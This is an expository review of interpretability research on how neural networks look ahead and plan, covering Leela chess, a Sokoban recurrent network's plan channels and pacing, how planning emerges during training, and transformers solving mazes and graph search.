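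To test that explanation, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 92.4% of 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%, and 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Random shifts had a much smaller effect. However, the same shift led Leela to solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a network pushed towards boldness will score better on them whether or not it had already found the answer. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the output, but it doesn't show that the preference was suppressing a finished solution in every recovered puzzle.

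Leela's training target would not have favored the safe move either. The network is trained to give each move a probability proportional to how often a tree search visits it. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. So the network was wrong by the standard it was trained on, probably because positions like these were rare or absent in its training games.

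Lookahead is therefore present but unreliable in forgotten puzzles. If a new version of Leela gave slightly less weight to safety, its score on them could rise sharply while its lookahead stayed the same. The shift in layer 13 had this effect on a small scale, adding almost four percentage points without changing the parameters.

### Other versions of Leela

Only one of these findings has been shown in other Leela networks. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four more, which had 10 or 15 layers and between 256 and 768 activations per square, and came from several generations of training. They did not repeat the patching, probing or attention experiments on those networks. No published study seems to have compared lookahead itself across Leela networks of different sizes, or across copies saved during training.

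The small network that Jenner and colleagues used to filter puzzles does not fill this gap. They kept only puzzles that it fails and never examined its activations for lookahead, so it might have none, or it might look ahead too unreliably to find the winning move.

Studying a finished network can show how much lookahead varies between positions, but not the order in which the network's parts formed. This network learned from games in which an earlier Leela network chose its moves by tree search, so training rewarded it for reproducing the results of looking ahead. That plausibly explains why lookahead arose, but not how quickly.

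Even the reuse of L12H12 at several distances is compatible with both gradual and sudden emergence. The head may have formed in a short stretch of training, giving the network several moves of look-ahead at once. Or it may have first linked the third move to the first and begun handling more distant moves much later. The Leela project publishes many of its networks, so researchers could run the existing tests on a series of them.

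## A trained Sokoban network taken apart

Unlike Leela, a recurrent network can keep its activations from one move to the next, so experimenters can try to change its plan and see whether it follows the new one over several moves. Two groups of researchers have done this with a network that plays Sokoban.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, and the player cannot pull. A box against an unbroken wall can only slide along it, because the player has no room to stand between the box and the wall. If no free target lies on that line, the level is lost, though the player may still have many moves left. A box can also block the only corridor to the others. A player who always makes the push that looks best at the moment will therefore fail many levels.

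The network comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). It is model-free, meaning it learns from rewards without an explicit model of the game. Earlier designers had given such networks a structure that copied a planning procedure, such as searching a tree of possible moves. Guez and colleagues used only standard components to see whether planning would arise anyway.

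They called their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Both groups studied a version with three layers, each of which outputs 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. To update a square, a layer reads that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Information therefore moves one square per update, except through a summary of the whole board that the layers also receive. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, which makes nine updates, and then carries its activations over to the next move. It has 1.29 million parameters, about 1% as many as Leela.

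Guez and colleagues trained the network on randomly generated levels with four boxes. After a billion moves, it solved 99% of new levels of the same kind, while three earlier designs with built-in planning structure solved between 56% and 84%. On levels with seven boxes, its score fell by only 3.5%.

They judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to handle unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. To test the last of these, they forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5%. They had chosen those levels because a simpler network failed each one ten times in a row. A recurrent network without the board-shaped layout gained nothing from the extra time.

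A large collection of learned rules of thumb might behave the same way, so Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. each trained a copy of the network and examined its activations. The copies differ because Bush et al. trained theirs for 250 million moves and Taufeeque et al. trained theirs for two billion.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues probed for two things at every square. One, described earlier, was the direction in which a box will next leave the square. The other was whether the player will later step onto it and, if so, from which direction. The right answer for most squares is "never", so they scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Giving a probe the surrounding squares as well barely helped, so the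 network stores the information about a square at that square.

Together, the answers for the whole board look like a drawn plan, with arrows that mostly connect into paths from boxes to targets and from the player to the boxes. The plans often contain small errors, especially in the player's path, but the network usually corrects them in later moves.

To test whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long route, until the player or box had set off along it. They counted a success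 only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Same, random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

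Edits made with random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely from one set of weights to the next. When the network has only two routes, disturbing one can be enough to make it take the other. The box edits in the third layer are the most convincing because random weights almost never had the same effect there.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 positions from the most difficult benchmark levels. They used the formula given earlier to edit the activations at a box's current square so that the network would push the box in a different direction. The edits worked 49.3% of the time on average. Many of the failures came from pushes that would have stranded the box, for example against a wall it would later need to leave. They therefore also calculated a best-case success rate, counting a position as a success if the network followed an edit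 towards any of the three alternative directions without stranding the box. This rate was 82.5%. The plan representation thus steers the network, but something else in the network can override it when the new push would obviously ruin the level. When they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and followed that.

Edits to the player's direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% in the best case, which seems to contradict the table. A likely reason, given in Taufeeque and colleagues' later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, is that the network's information about the player's path affects its moves only while the player is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues built levels for this test in which the player walks to the boxes first, so they isolated moves without pushes, while the benchmark positions mixed the two.

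The box probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure is not comparable with the seven moves found for Leela, because the arrows show which way a box will leave a square but not when. A level has four boxes, and the route for the last one can be in place early and stay correct while the player spends dozens of steps on the others. Sokoban also has no opponent whose replies could upset the plan. The 50 steps measure how far in advance the network holds a correct route, which is a looser sense of depth than the number of moves it must work through to choose the next one.

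### More computation, longer plans

Thinking steps also show how the plan develops. Bush and colleagues made their network stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, and read off the plan after each pass. Both probes increasingly matched the network's later behavior. They attribute the improvement to deeper search.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the plan's length as well as its accuracy, adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of arrows that started at boxes. Both increased over the first few thinking steps. Extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. Six extra steps increased the share of medium levels solved by 4.7%, but the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

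The same experiment suggests what goes wrong when a plan is too short. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it otherwise put the first box on a target about four steps too early. With the extra computation, it delayed that box and finished the level. The longer plan therefore corrected greedy play, which can make a Sokoban level unsolvable. Plan length grows gradually, but the added length can let the network solve a level on which it would otherwise make an irreversible mistake.

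### Pacing

The trained network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that training rewarded it because it gives the network more computation before it commits to a push. The network loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for solving a level, so a two-step circle would increase its expected score if it raised the chance of solving the level by more than two percentage points.

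They collected 13,702 circles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps, when the plan is still forming. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at matching moments elsewhere. The plan then improved about 60% faster per step than at other times.

Those comparisons would also fit a network that dithers whenever its plan is poor, but two interventions make that less likely. Forcing the network to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. And when Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network followed its original route for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of levels. They also trained new copies of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking. As that penalty shrank, standing still replaced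 more of the walking in circles, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant. They allow that a few circles are accidents.

The 4.7% gain from forced thinking steps probably understates how much the network depends on extra computation, because the network already gives itself extra time on some levels by pacing. A copy that had learned to pace more effectively could gain less from the forced steps even if its lookahead were no worse.

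### Whether the network searches

Both groups agree that the network represents a plan and uses it, but they disagreed about how it arrives at one. Bush and colleagues likened the process to a parallel, bidirectional search. Arrows extend forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several paths grow at the same time. Bidirectional search is efficient because two short searches that meet in the middle usually examine fewer states than one long search.

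They also saw signs that the network evaluates its plans. In one level, the first plan pushed a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the player couldn't have got behind it to push it round the bend or reached another box beyond it. Over the next few rounds of computation, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. In other examples, the network changed which box would go to which target. These are individual cases in levels designed to make the plan easy to see, and Bush and colleagues present them as suggestive.

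Taufeeque and colleagues saw plans change too, but found no sign that the network held rival plans at the same time or had a mechanism for choosing between them. They trained a probe to find a value for each plan and failed. They also compared the network with A*, a standard search program that repeatedly extends whichever partial plan looks shortest overall. If the network worked in a similar way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* examined more positions, but the two were unrelated. On this basis they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

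Neither failure is strong evidence. The network could represent value in a form the probe did not detect, and different levels would be hard for a search that used different heuristics from A*. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. Making progress required tracing how one arrow in the plan leads to the next.

### How a path forms

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines the inner workings of a trained Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan directly from individual channels, without probes. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the player will push a box on that square downwards. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold the routes of boxes, of the player or of both. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of medium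 levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 path channels picked at random lowered it by 41.3%.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel holds the second box's direction until the first box has passed, and then that direction moves to the short-term channel.

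Kernels are the small grids of weights with which a layer reads neighbouring squares. By examining them, Taufeeque and colleagues could explain how a route takes shape:

1. **Starting.** Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and activate a few squares next to each box, pointing away from it, and a few next to each target, pointing towards it.
2. **Extending.** Others copy an activation to the next square in the same direction. Separate kernels extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker ones make a path turn, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it.
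3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and boxes add negative numbers to the path channels, which prevents a path from running through a wall or past its target.
4. **Backing up.** The extending kernels also spread negative numbers. When a path runs into a dead end, the negative value there travels back along it and weakens it, and another branch can take over.
5. **Choosing.** Where two short-term paths point in different directions from the same square, each reduces the other's activation. The stronger one soon suppresses the weaker.

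Other channels then combine the box routes with the player's own route and pick out the next move.

To study backing up, the experimenters used a level in which a path growing from the target goes straight on at a junction, turns and hits a wall. The network then abandons that branch, takes the other one and connects with the path growing from the box. When they made the negative activations at the wall positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall. They repeated this edit wherever a path had weakened sharply beside a negative activation, in positions from 512 levels. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but in only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative activations also come from competition between paths.

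To test how the network chooses between routes, the experimenters built a level with two equally good ways to push a box to a target, either down then right or right then down. After the first round of computation, both routes appeared with nearly equal activations. Within two steps, only one was still active. When the experimenters removed the kernels through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

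This changes the answer Taufeeque and colleagues gave a year earlier. The network does hold rival routes at the same time, and it has a mechanism that selects one. The paper also supports Bush and colleagues' account, since paths grow from both ends and the network drops those that run into obstacles. Four more copies, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extending kernels, and most showed the same suppression pattern.

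Whether this is search in the strict sense depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the strength of a path's activation works like a value, since targets strengthen it, obstacles weaken it and the strongest path is selected. But the reward used to train the network falls by 0.1 with each step, so a true measure of value would rank a short route above a long one. The activations contain no such penalty, and short routes are usually selected only because they connect first.

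Another experiment separates the two explanations. The level had one route of 13 squares and one of 7, and the experimenters started the network with both routes drawn in except for the last two squares before the target. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with stronger activation because it ran in a straight line. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. It was selecting the route that connected sooner or more strongly, without comparing the lengths of the two. The network evaluates whether a route works and how quickly it forms, and does so square by square instead of over complete plans. This is at most a partial form of search if search requires choosing the plan with the highest predicted value, but it counts as planning under the looser definition that Bush and colleagues use.

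The mechanism also doesn't explain all of the network's play. The network sometimes pushes one box, switches to a second and returns to the first to save walking, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain what makes it switch or when. Moving an obstacle's edge or the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. If the network compares complete plans for all four boxes, it would do so in the unexplained part of the computation, so the evidence doesn't rule out a fuller search.

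### How far a path can reach

Plans lengthen with computation because the extending kernels carry a path one square further with each update. With several layers and repeated passes, the network can cover a few squares per move. On one 20×20 board, paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. In this design, planning depth therefore almost has to increase gradually with computation. A transformer like Leela, whose attention heads can link any two squares in a single layer, has no such limit, so the Sokoban result is weak evidence about how depth grows in other networks.

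Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of the network, which accepts only boards of the training size, with a simple probe that reads off the next move, so that they could run the rest of the network on larger boards. They tested it on zigzag levels, where a box has to travel along one long winding path with no real choices on the way. The network solved every size up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had.

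*Path Channels* traces such failures to activations that fade as a path gets longer. The network had trained only on small boards, so its kernels were just strong enough for the distances on them. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain these activations by 1.2, without further training, extended the limit to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for one large maze got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic. All-or-nothing scoring therefore shows a sudden loss of ability between board sizes 15 and 16, although the underlying activation weakens gradually with distance.

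## Networks examined at successive points in training

The finished Sokoban network plans, but only copies saved during training can show when that ability arose.

An early study of this kind examined AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, choosing moves with a neural network and a tree search. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed copies of the network from different points in training for human chess concepts, such as which side has more valuable pieces. The network first learned roughly what each piece is worth. It then picked up much of basic opening play in a short period and refined it over hundreds of thousands of further training steps. Most of these concepts describe the current board, and AlphaZero used its tree search to look ahead, so this timeline reveals little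 about lookahead inside the network.

### Fifty copies from the first fifth of a run

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their Sokoban network every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. They trained new probes for each copy because the right answers, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a square, depend on how that copy plays. They ran each copy on 1,000 levels to train its probes and on 500 more to test them.

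Most of the improvement in the probes' F1 scores over the first 50 million moves of training, for both boxes and the player, came early. At 50 million moves, the scores were still somewhat below those for the finished network, where the box probe on the third layer reached an F1 of 0.87, averaged over its five possible answers, and a probe on the raw board reached 0.25. Bush and colleagues infer that the plan representation kept improving slightly for the rest of training. But they compared only the scores at 50 million and 250 million moves, so the improvement could have been steady or could have stopped soon after 50 million.

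These scores are harder to interpret than those for a finished network. Early in training, a network moves almost at random, so no probe could predict its path well. As it learns to play consistently, its future moves become easier to predict, perhaps even from the board alone. A rising score can therefore reflect more consistent play as well as a better representation of plans. Retraining the raw-board probes for each saved copy of the network would help separate the two.

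Their second test is less affected by this problem. They repeated their thinking-step test on each copy and measured how much the probe's score rose between the first and last of the 15 passes through the layers. Erratic play would lower both scores, so a rise between them is better evidence that the copy was improving a plan. This ability also appeared early in training.

Finally, they counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy failed without thinking steps but solved with five. Across copies, this count correlated strongly with probe scores. Copies with poorly formed plans gained little from the extra steps, and the benefit became reliable only once the probes scored well. The same pattern held in each of the network's three layers. Copies whose plans improved more during the thinking steps also tended to solve more additional levels.

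Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither depends on the other. These plots also have no time axis, so they can't show whether the plan representation appeared before the benefit or at the same time. The link between plan improvement and levels gained is more persuasive, because one would expect it if the copies were using the extra passes to plan. The count of levels gained may be slightly too high. Bush and colleagues describe counting levels that a copy solved only with thinking steps, without subtracting any that it solved only without them, so chance differences between two attempts would produce some gain even in a copy that could not use the extra time.

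Bush and colleagues edited plans only in the fully trained network. The 50 copies saved during training therefore show when the plan became decodable, but give only indirect evidence of when the network began to use it. Repeating the edits on every copy would show whether there was a delay between the two.

### A run of two billion moves

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their copy of the network eight times as long. They measured the gain from thinking as the share of levels solved with eight thinking steps minus the share solved with none. Most of the gain appeared in the first 70 million moves, or 3.5% of the run. Over the rest of the run, the gain kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

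Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues have described this result in different ways. The abstract of the paper's 2024 version says the benefit of extra computation "rapidly emerges" early in training and later fades only on easier levels. The 2025 version says most of the effect "steeply appears" within 70 million moves. In their July 2024 blog post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, they wrote that the network "gradually learned to plan ahead" over two billion moves.

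The descriptions "rapidly" and "gradually" are compatible if the first refers to the gain from thinking steps and the second to the network's overall skill. Most of the gain from thinking steps had appeared before 100 million moves, but the network kept improving long afterwards. Without any thinking steps, it solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million moves and 76.6% after two billion.

The decline in the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the parameters, does not explain why most of the gain came so early. The rate fell linearly to 1% of its starting value, but after 70 million moves it was still at about 97%.

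Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller version of the network, which has one layer instead of three and applies that layer once per move. They calculated this network's gain by comparing its score without thinking steps to its best score with any number of them. The best of several noisy scores will usually exceed a single one even if thinking does not help, so this method somewhat overstates the gain.

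### Why the gain can shrink while planning improves

The gain from thinking steps is the score with them minus the score without them, so it shrinks whenever the second score catches up with the first. This can happen in several ways, only some of which involve less planning.

The simplest explanation for a shrinking gain from thinking steps is that the network has fewer failures left to correct. After 100 million moves it already solved 95.4% of ordinary levels, so thinking could add at most 4.6 percentage points. By the end of training it solved 99.3%, which left room for 0.7. On medium levels, its failure rate fell from 52.1% to 23.4% over the same period. Six thinking steps add 4.7 points there for the finished network, which is a fifth of its failures. If they had added ten points after 100 million moves, that would also have been about a fifth of the failures, so the gain would have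 halved without thinking becoming less effective.

The network may also need less extra time because it plans faster. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the player can push a nearby box straight onto a target at the entrance to a corridor, an attractive move that blocks the way to another box at the far end. Their finished network solved at least half of the levels without thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed two steps to reach that mark at ten squares and three at fourteen. If further training let the network plan ten squares ahead in its normal time, thinking steps would help less on those levels because its planning had improved.

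Better-timed pacing would also shrink the gain, because it would leave less for the forced thinking steps to add.

The remaining explanation does involve less planning. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network learns better rules of thumb for medium levels, including when it is safe to put a box on the nearest target. Their training setup rewards speed by penalizing each step and multiplying future rewards by 0.97 for every step of delay, so a reward 30 steps away counts for only 40% of its value. This favors replacing slow planning with a quick rule wherever the rule works.

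Probes could help separate these explanations. If plans in late copies were as long and accurate as in earlier ones while the gain from thinking fell, the network would probably not have stopped planning. The existing measurements don't allow this comparison because Bush and colleagues probed copies up to 50 million moves, while the decline in the other network came after its first 70 million.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a standard non-recurrent image-processing design that keeps no activations between moves. It can't use thinking steps, so its gain from them is zero by construction. Yet a probe on its activations predicted the directions in which boxes would move with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the result for the recurrent network. A test based only on thinking steps would therefore miss the ResNet's plan representation.

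Test scores don't distinguish the two designs either. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted each copy's score on harder levels against its score on easier ones, the ResNet and the recurrent networks fell on nearly the same curve. If a recurrent network had suddenly acquired an ability that the ResNet lacked, and that ability mattered most on hard levels, its copies' scores should have moved away from that curve. Either the ResNet developed a similar ability, as its probe results suggest, or this comparison is too coarse to detect the difference.

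### How sharp a rise looks

Copies of the network saved a million moves apart cannot show the course of a change that takes less than a million moves. This interval is fairly coarse, because in Taufeeque and colleagues' run the training program adjusted the parameters once every 5,120 moves, or about 195 times per million moves. The first 70 million moves, 3.5% of the run, include about 13,700 adjustments, so a rise over that period is still the result of thousands of small changes.

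The length of the run also matters, because the same rise could look sudden in a longer run and gradual in a shorter one. Seventy million moves would be 28% of the run that Bush and colleagues used, and would extend beyond the 50 million moves covered by their saved copies.

Neither group measured how the timing of onset varies between training runs. Bush and colleagues repeated their probing with five random starting points, but these were for the probes, and all the copies came from a single network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five networks of each design to compare learning curves and found large swings over time, but their main results on thinking steps come from one selected network. In another run, the benefit of thinking steps might begin earlier or later, or develop over a longer period.

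Combining several runs can also obscure how each network learned. Suppose five networks each acquire lookahead abruptly, after 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 million moves. Their mean score rises in five small steps and looks fairly gradual, while the median stays flat until 40 million moves and then jumps to its final level. Neither curve shows how much the timing differed, so it is better to plot each run separately.

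Averaging over levels can also hide abrupt changes. A level may need a plan of a certain length, and a network whose plans are slightly too short will fail it. If plan length grows gradually during training, each level may switch abruptly from failed to solved. The same network's average success rate will then rise smoothly on a test set whose levels need plans of many different lengths, and sharply on one whose levels all need the same length.

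The scale of the horizontal axis can have just as large an effect. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal numbers of moves. On a logarithmic axis, they stand for equal multiples, so going from 1 to 4 million moves takes up as much space as going from 256 to 1,024 million. Consider an invented network that gains two percentage points from thinking steps each time its training is quadrupled:

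| Moves in training | Gain from thinking steps (points) | Position on a linear axis | Position on a logarithmic axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 4 million | 2 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 16 million | 4 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 64 million | 6 | 6.3% | 60% |
| 256 million | 8 | 25% | 80% |
| 1,024 million | 10 | 100% | 100% |

On the linear axis, the network makes 60% of its gain in the first 6% of the run, which looks like a jump followed by a long, slow rise. On the logarithmic axis, the same numbers form a straight line. If a network improved by the same amount with every move, its curve would be straight on the linear axis, but on the logarithmic axis it would stay almost flat for most of the width and then rise steeply, with three quarters of the gain in the last fifth of the axis.

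The ResNet solved 18.6% of medium levels after 100 million moves, 39.7% after 500 million, 50.0% after a billion and 59.4% after two billion. Its gains slowed from about 5 points per 100 million moves to 2 and then to 1, but they stayed almost constant per doubling of training, at about 9 to 10 points.

A linear axis is better for showing how much of a training run an ability takes to develop, and a logarithmic axis is better for comparing runs of very different lengths. A claim of sudden onset is safest if the rise is narrow on both. If the invented network had instead made its whole gain between 30 and 34 million moves, the rise would have taken up 0.4% of the linear axis and 2% of the logarithmic one.

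The main result for the Sokoban network is less clear-cut. The first 70 million moves take up 3.5% of a linear axis for the whole run, but 56% of a logarithmic axis that starts at one million moves. If the gain rose throughout that period, its onset was sudden on the linear axis and gradual on the logarithmic one. If nearly all of the gain came between 50 and 70 million moves, the rise would fill about 1% of the linear axis and 4% of the logarithmic one, and would count as sudden on both.

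## Small networks trained on mazes and graphs

The Sokoban runs don't show clearly when planning begins, partly because the game requires many skills at once. Finding a route through a maze or a graph is simpler. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with connections between some of them. A maze is a graph whose nodes are squares and whose connections are the openings between them. Textbook algorithms solve the problem exactly, so researchers know what a correct computation looks like and can check whether a network performs it. They can also generate as many examples as they want and vary the path length, number of branches, amount of data or number of layers one at a time. But most of the networks are tiny and the puzzles are artificial, so the findings may not apply to a chess network or a language model.

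### Maps of mazes

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers with fewer than ten million parameters to solve mazes presented as text. Each text lists the openings between squares in random order, then the start, the target and the squares of the shortest path. At test time the network receives everything except the path, which it must write. The stronger of the two networks they examined wrote exactly the right path in 82.4% of new 6×6 mazes with forks. Its path ended at the target in 99.2% of them, sometimes by going through a wall.

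They then trained linear probes on activations at the token that marks the start of the path, to predict which sides of each square had walls. Probes on the second layer did best and could rebuild most of the maze from that one token. In copies of the network saved during training, this map became clearer in the same periods in which maze solving improved most sharply. They liken this to grokking, in which performance on unseen examples improves abruptly during training. Shared timing doesn't show that the map caused the improvement, and they call the evidence incomplete. Some networks in their wider sweep solved mazes well without a map that the probes could decode, although the best had one.

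Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested whether networks use such a map. Their two networks, each with about 19 million parameters, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. To find the map, they trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and looked for features that each represented one opening. Switching on the feature for an opening that did not exist could make the network draw its path through the wall, and did so in 35% of cases in one of the networks. Switching features off to close an opening was generally less effective.

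These experiments show that the networks use an internal map of the maze, but neither study shows lookahead. The map represents the maze's current layout, much as a chess network's activations represent the current board, and neither group looked for activations that represent squares later in the path. Adding an opening changes the puzzle, so it would affect a network that traced the route in advance as well as one that followed a rule such as "take the opening nearest the target". The abrupt improvement that Ivanitskiy and colleagues saw in training is therefore the onset of a map, which may be necessary for lookahead but could exist without it.

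The stronger network chose the right first step in 86.7% of mazes with forks, but got 98.0% of randomly chosen path tokens right. This gap suggests that foresight matters more at the first step, which may require working out which of several branches leads to the target, while later steps often just continue along a corridor.

### How far the layers can reach

The number of layers limits how far a network can trace a route in one pass. The simplest method follows one connection per layer, so *L* layers can trace at most *L* steps. Xu and colleagues used a star-shaped puzzle, in which several branches of equal length run out from a centre. It is easier to trace the route back from the target, which is called backward chaining, because each node on a branch has only one neighbour closer to the centre. A network that starts from the centre has to keep track of all the branches.

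Xu and colleagues found signs of backward chaining in the small network they trained from scratch. They measured how much of the last token's attention to the graph went to the branch containing the target. Networks that had failed to learn the puzzle gave that branch very close to 1/*k* of this attention, the share it would get if attention were spread evenly over *k* branches. Networks that had succeeded on puzzles with three or more branches gave it much more, and their attention moved from the target end towards the centre through the layers. This is weaker evidence than patching, because a network can attend to a token without its answer depending on it.

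A faster method is possible. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, call it path merging. The activations for each node hold the set of nodes that one can reach from it, and in each layer a node adds the set held by a node at the edge of its own. Take a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, each connected to the next:

1. The first layer reads the connections, so node 1 holds node 2.
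2. In the second layer, node 1 reads node 2's set and now reaches node 3.
3. In the third layer, it reads node 3's set, which extends to node 5.
4. In the fourth layer, it reads node 5's set, which extends to node 9.

Here the first layer only reads connections and each later layer doubles the reach, so four layers cover eight steps and a fifth would cover sixteen. *L* layers cover up to 2^(*L*−1) steps this way, or 2^*L* if the first layer also doubles the reach.

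Theorists have proved related results for idealised transformers. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up. For any *k* ≥ 3, they construct a *k*-layer transformer that looks 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead when it picks the next node. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can work out which nodes are connected in graphs of diameter up to 3^*L*, where the diameter is the distance between the two nodes farthest apart. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites earlier theory by Sanford and colleagues, which suggests that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

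| Layers | One step per layer | Doubling in every layer | Ma and Sojoudi's construction | Ye and colleagues' limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 81 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 9 | 729 |
| 8 | 8 | 256 | 33 | 6,561 |

Networks have whole numbers of layers, so these limits on path length rise in jumps. If each layer doubles the number of steps a network can cover, four layers reach 16 steps and five reach 32. On a test where every path has 20 steps, adding a fifth layer would make an impossible task possible.

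These limits describe what some choice of parameters could do, and trained networks seem to fall well short of them. To see how their networks worked on 2,000 graphs, Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights one at a time, kept those that affected the answer, and used patching to find which nodes each one depended on. Path merging explained almost all the examples in the trained networks, and the method did not detect it in an untrained one. But many of the merges did not combine the largest sets available. The network had six layers and never needed to look more than 20 steps ahead, so it could do its training task without doubling its reach every time. A network trained on puzzles needing up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but not more.

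### What the training examples teach

Saparov and colleagues define the lookahead a puzzle needs as the length of the path to the target or of the longest wrong path from the start, whichever is shorter. They use the shorter one because a network can find the answer either by reaching the target or by following every wrong path to its end. In graphs with random connections, the lookahead is usually one or two. A network trained on such graphs did badly on puzzles that needed five steps, even though its training data included some. The researchers therefore generated graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. A network of the same design trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tried.

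Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points at each graph size. As the graphs grew, the proportion of networks that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training examples shrank towards zero. A study that trained only one network per graph size could therefore see a sudden failure at some size, and another study with different starting points might see it at a different size. The researchers then limited the graphs to 31 nodes and varied the size of the network. Larger networks sooner reached a partial solution where the loss stalls, but network size had no clear relation to how much more training they needed to reach the full solution. Networks still struggled with large graphs when allowed to write out the steps of the search. Saparov and colleagues allow that much larger networks might behave differently.

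Ye and colleagues suggest one reason why the choice of examples matters so much. In their analysis, graphs whose diameter is within the network's limit push training towards the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond it push training towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each node has. What the network learns depends on which group makes up most of the training data. When they restricted the data to graphs within the limit, standard transformers learned the algorithm too. One inference from their theorem is that adding a layer could bring most of a fixed set of graphs within the limit and switch the network from the rule of thumb to the algorithm, which would look like a sudden onset as network size increases. This can't explain the failures Saparov and colleagues saw on larger graphs if those graphs were already within the limit.

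### Paths that need foresight

Language models usually learn by predicting each token from the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan, in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), identified a problem with using this method to teach path-finding. Suppose a network has to write the whole path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a target at the end of one of *k* branches, each *m* nodes long. Only the first node requires foresight, because in training the network is then given the correct first node and can follow the branch from there. A network that guesses the branch and then follows the connections gets, on average, a fraction (1/*k* + *m* − 1)/*m* of the tokens right in training. With five branches of five nodes, this is 84%, although the network picks the right branch only one time in five.

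Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people watching. They reported that transformers trained in the usual way failed completely at such puzzles. To prevent the cheat, they made the network write its whole path before any correction, so that it could not rely on the correct earlier nodes. This is slow because the network has to generate the tokens one at a time.

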